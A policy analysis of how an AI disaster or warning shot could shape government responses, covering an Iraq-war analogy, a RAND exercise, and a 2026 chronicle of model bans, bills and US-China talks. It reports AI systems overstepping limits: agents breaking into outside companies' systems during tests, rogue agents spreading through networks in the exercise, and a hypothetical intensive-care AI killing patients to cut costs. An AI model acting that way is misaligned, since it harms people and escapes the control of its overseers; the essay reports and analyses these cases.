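George W. Bush campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy, and no single faction dominated his administration. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld belonged to a group that wanted to use American power to spread democracy and remove hostile regimes, and a think tank close to them had been calling for regime change in Iraq since the late 1990s. Secretary of State Colin Powell was more cautious, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, was mainly interested in Russia and China. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) notes that the September 11 attacks reversed the administration's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad.

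Shlegeris argues that the September 11 attacks made Cheney and Rumsfeld's faction dominant because they roughly fitted its view of the world. Bush kept asking whether Iraq was connected to the attacks, and it wasn't. But the faction already had a reason to attack Iraq, and the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction made it easier to persuade others. The public had not been demanding an invasion before the administration argued for one. The attacks also led officials to fear much larger ones. Cheney was frightened by war games in which terrorists released smallpox and killed millions.

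By the same logic, an AI disaster could lead to policies that have little to do with its cause. Shlegeris suggests that an extreme case of people deliberately using AI to do harm could empower those who mainly worry about AI taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Iraq as a precedent for politicians turning a minor catastrophe into a ban on superintelligence. A faction that wants a national AGI project could use a catastrophe in the same way.

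Shlegeris says he is no expert on the Iraq war, and it is a single case. Holding office may also have mattered more than having a plan ready, because the people with the plan for Iraq were already vice president and secretary of defense. He adds that the war was badly run and did lasting political damage to its supporters. A clumsy pause or a failed national project could discredit its own supporters in the same way.

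### Eight conditions for an effective warning

A 2026 analysis on LessWrong, which supports halting development of more capable general AI, lists eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet to produce effective limits. It applies them to several possible events, including an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

| Condition | What it requires | A cyberattack on infrastructure |
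|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Yes; hackers did this before capable AI agents existed |
| Timely | It comes early enough for governments to act | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if it interrupts services people depend on |
| Sudden | The harm arrives in one recognizable moment | Doubtful; smaller attacks may accustom people to it |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people already thought possible | Only if the damage or the AI's skill is unusual |
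| Attribution | People believe AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Response availability | A credible policy is ready, with well-placed advocates | Depends on preparation, whatever the event |

The technical damage an attack does has little effect on how strong an impression it makes. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, never reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, and the shortages led to panic buying and long lines at gas stations.

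An attack of that kind could still fail to persuade people to restrain AI. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own Claude Code agent had done most of the work. The company then argued that the same abilities were also essential for defense. After a larger attack, governments might accept this argument and buy more AI. According to the LessWrong analysis, they would eventually stop believing it if the disruption continued, but nobody knows how much damage that would take. If a hostile state launched the attack, perhaps during a wider crisis, the public would direct most of its anger at that state.

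### Who takes the blame

Much of the disagreement is about whether people would blame AI, and how soon. lc imagines a disaster in which a famous company has no way to deny responsibility, while skeptics expect confusion about the cause. In one forum writer's scenario, an AI that runs intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital reports a power failure and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on some other explanation or stopped following the story.

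Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, expects a similar delay after a cyberattack, because an AI's work could look like that of an unusually skilled team of hackers. The LessWrong analysis is more optimistic, since autonomous agents can be recognized when they work faster than any person could. Both may be right. Investigators might find the evidence within weeks, but Leicht points out that the policy window opens when the harm occurs, not when its cause becomes known.

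*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", a two-hour exercise that RAND, an American research organization, ran four times, starting in the spring of 2025. Each time, a different group played the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players in all, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the first turn, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

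The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues also report that uncertainty about further attacks led players to favor more aggressive responses.

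This is good evidence that blame would shape the first decisions, although a game cannot show what a real president would do. The players also learned the answer after a week, while a real government might have to wait much longer. If it mobilized against China in the meantime, it could antagonize the partner it turned out to need.

### Defense, rivals and ready plans

Unlike nuclear power, AI may help contain the damage it causes, because one AI can find and repair the weaknesses that another exploits. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, some players argued that AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defenses, and they wanted a plan for keeping AI research and development going during an attack. The plans that Smith and colleagues list do not include one for halting the development of more capable AI. The players had two hours to manage an emergency, so the omission does not show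 that they would have opposed a halt later.

A government could pause the training of more capable models and still use its existing ones for defense. To justify speeding up, officials would also have to believe that the existing models were not good enough. Open-weight models make this easier to believe, since attackers could keep modifying them regardless of the law. Leicht suggests that a cyberattack might not affect AI policy at all, if governments responded by tightening security rules for power and water companies and left AI developers alone.

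The two sides also differ over how a rival state would affect the response. Bucky, a commenter on lc's post, pointed out that a country can prevent meltdowns at home by banning reactors at home, whatever its neighbors do. A country that halted AI alone would still be exposed to AI built elsewhere, so having a rival is a reason against restraint. In the RAND exercise, however, participants in every run considered cooperation with China vital once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. They wanted a back channel set up before any such crisis, as well as ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency.

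Finally, the sides disagree about whose plan would be ready. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the response could easily go either way, so preparation could make a large difference. Advocates of a race have an advantage here, because the US-China commission's proposal for long-term contracts and priority orders needs only one government's approval, while an international pause needs a rival's consent and a way to check compliance. Governments can rarely arrange either in the few weeks after a shock. Advocates of restraint could more easily get limits on American companies, which might satisfy the public's demand for action.

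Leicht warns that the first shock may influence policy more than later ones, even if it has little to do with the greatest dangers. A fake video that caused a stock market panic, for example, could bring in a new set of experts and lead to laws about media platforms. By the time a more relevant disaster happened, politicians would already have taken sides and written their bills. He compares this to the Maginot Line, fortifications France built for another war like the First World War, which German forces went around in 1940.

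Positions in Washington had not yet hardened in this way by the summer of 2026. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) described the Trump administration as wavering between the cases for controlling AI and for racing China, and said many leading companies wanted to believe both.

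## What governments did after the AI alarms of 2026

Two developments caused the AI alarms of 2026. Anthropic built a model that it considered too good at hacking to release, and AI agents from several companies entered other organizations' computers during tests. Neither involved mass deaths, so they are only a partial test of the forecasts about an AI disaster. Governments' responses show which officials took charge and how long their restrictions lasted, but not what a government would do if thousands of its citizens died.

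### The Mythos ban

The first alarm came on April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about fifty organizations so they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also called these abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

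That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of Wall Street banks about the model at an urgent meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety measures. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, it was considering a formal role in vetting new models while still treating beating China as an existential priority, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must.

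Trump was due to sign a milder order on May 21 but canceled the ceremony, saying the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get "in the way of that lead". On June 2 he signed a version titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Much of the rest directs agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and give AI tools to cyber defenders.

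In *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026), a policy analyst warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Ten days later the government acted against Anthropic, using export-control law rather than the policy.

Anthropic released two new models on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted users, and Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version, went to the public. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's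 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted.

The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 because officials feared that hostile users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness it had seen was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The government also held back OpenAI's newest model over similar fears.

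On June 26 the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give officials early access to its most capable models, share intelligence about threats and supply computing power for government tests. Bove (2026) judged in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the market had effectively returned to where it stood before the ban.

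The US government kept a leading AI model off the market for 18 days without a new law or a prior attack. This counts against the view that Washington would be too slow or too divided to restrain a powerful company. But the ban was not a pause, because it only restricted access to two finished models and set no limit on training better ones. Federal agencies were also among the first users to get Mythos 5 back. Some companies replaced Fable 5 with cheaper Chinese models during the ban, as opponents of unilateral restraint would have predicted.

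### Agents in other companies' systems

The second alarm began on July 16, when Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On July 21 OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done the same, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

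These incidents partly matched lc's scenario for a shutdown, since famous American companies admitted their own models were responsible. But the harm was far smaller than lc had imagined, and the labs stayed open.

Congress responded with bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Lieu's office has acknowledged that the bill, as written, does not cover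 open-weight models.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make the NSA's review mandatory and add penalties. The blogger TheZvi explained in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act also contains an emergency shutdown power but would put enforcement under a new official in the Commerce Department. Two of these three bills would therefore restrain companies by giving more power to a security agency, and none would stop the armed forces from developing their own AI.

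The White House launched its Gold Eagle initiative on July 14 to carry out part of the June order. It was not a response to the Hugging Face attack, which was disclosed two days later. Gold Eagle began as a clearinghouse in which government and industry use AI to find and repair software flaws. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). On August 14 the government reduced it to a service that sorts reports and removes duplicates for an existing system, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

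Many people building AI wanted governments to do more. By July 30, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the petition. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that both companies said they had halted some development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. At least in public, both seemed to prefer mutual restraint, as states do in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

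The administration was still arguing against new rules. On September 1 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in a copyright case, saying that legal obstacles to the AI industry threatened national security and helped foreign adversaries. At a meeting of G20 ministers on September 1 and 2, the United States won unanimous support for its nonbinding "Carolina Principles", under which governments should write new AI rules only where existing laws are inadequate.

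### Calls for a pause, and talks with China

In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Sanders called on senators to meet about the danger, and in mid-September Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed pausing advanced AI development. Insiders' warnings, rather than a new incident, had set off this wave of alarm, and it concerned humanity's survival much more directly than the debate over Mythos had.

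President Trump adopted neither senator's proposal. He named the leaders of his Super Intelligence Force and discussed the subject with China. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Players in RAND's exercise had wanted such a back channel in place before a crisis.

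Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

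The talks are evidence against the simplest version of the securitized race, in which alarm about AI drives the two powers further apart. They are weak evidence for a pause, because neither government made a concession that the other could verify.

| Response in 2026 | Did it limit AI? | Did it move control to security agencies? | Did it speed AI up? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review order, June 2 | No | Yes; the NSA director decides which models qualify | It promoted AI for cyber defense | Yes; the White House says the review framework is complete |
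| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Yes, access but not training | Partly; Commerce acted, but the Pentagon and NSA had a say | No | No; lifted after 18 days |
| Gold Eagle, July 14 | No | Partly; the Treasury shares control with two security departments | It promoted AI for cyber defense | Only in reduced form |
| Kill Switch Act, July 23 | It would allow shutdown orders | It would, to Homeland Security | No | Not enacted |
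| Warner's bill | It would require review | It would, to the NSA | No | Not enacted |
| Sanders and Warren proposals, September | They would ban superintelligence or pause advanced AI | No | No | Not enacted |
| Carolina Principles, September 2 | No; they discourage new rules | No | Possibly, by keeping regulation light | Nonbinding |
| US-China talks, September and November | No binding limit | No | No | Too early to tell |

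### Security agencies or resilience

The NSA's prominence in these plans fits a warning in *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) that intelligence agencies and the military become the easy fallback when civilian agencies cannot respond to an AI threat. A dangerous ability may appear suddenly, before civilian officials have tests for it, standards to apply or enough technical staff. Security agencies already have expertise in their own fields, but they favor secrecy and central control and have little experience regulating domestic industry. They could then persuade political leaders that a crackdown is the only choice.

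Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect open-weight models to be an early target of government action, because attackers can strip out their safeguards after release. They also worry that, after what happened in June, a company that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell a government that could respond with a ban. To avoid this, they want the government to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before the next alarm.

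The Mythos ban only partly supports their argument. The Commerce Department is a civilian agency, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, helped Bessent settle the dispute. Washington's bad relations with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted, may have mattered as much as any lack of technical staff. The argument fits Warner's bill better, because the bill would give an intelligence agency a permanent regulatory job.

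The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposed an alternative in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written before the June order. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The Mythos ban did all three. They compare such measures with nuclear nonproliferation, which can rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to keep adding restrictions.

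Kapoor and Narayanan would invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Earlier computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the remedy was better software and faster repairs rather than limits on who could use the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They say governments neglect this work because it needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. Gold Eagle, which shrank a month after its launch, is an example of this difficulty.

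Resilience also has limits. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that defenders could repair software within weeks of seeing Mythos, but vaccines and stockpiles take far longer. Kapoor and Narayanan write mainly about people who misuse AI. Stronger defenses would also help against an agent that escapes its developer's control, but they would not make the next agent easier to control.

### Planning for the day after

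AI companies are preparing for a much larger shock. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, October 9) that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have been privately working through scenarios for a public revolt after a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises do not treat any scenario as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

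The planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down, but they doubt that a shutdown would hold. Congress might not understand the technology well enough to write workable rules. The economy now depends on data center spending, so a halt could cause a serious downturn. People could also still do harm with open-weight models they had already downloaded, and most security professionals think only other AI systems can counter these models.

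These companies would lose a lot from a shutdown, so their doubts deserve some suspicion. The economic obstacle is real, but it is smaller for a narrow limit on training more capable models than for a ban on all use of AI, and a narrow limit would leave existing models available for defense. The companies' planning may matter more than the predictions behind it. They are mainly educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. If the lesson Shlegeris drew from Iraq is right, such work has the most influence at this stage.

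A recent attack on South Korean financial firms suggests how hard it could be to assign blame. A hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal bank customers' data, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. After a larger attack of this kind, politicians could disagree about whether to blame China, open-weight models or Anthropic.

### The midterms and after

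Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterm elections. They take control in January 2027, so supporters of restraint would control committees and hearings if a disaster happened that year. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the agenda. Strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), but it would still need Trump's signature. The same analysis found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is not a mandate for a pause.

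Governments may also have an industry proposal to work with. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They proposed measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, though he offered to collaborate. Governments would need a measure that the labs could not game in order to turn such an agreement into a pause.

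On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had told the US government first and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

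Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards that the discovery does not affect. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed the finding, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The first official advice was to repair the vulnerable systems, as Kapoor and Narayanan would recommend, but it came from security agencies working partly in secret. Those agencies also break codes, so the discovery gives them a reason to want more capable models.
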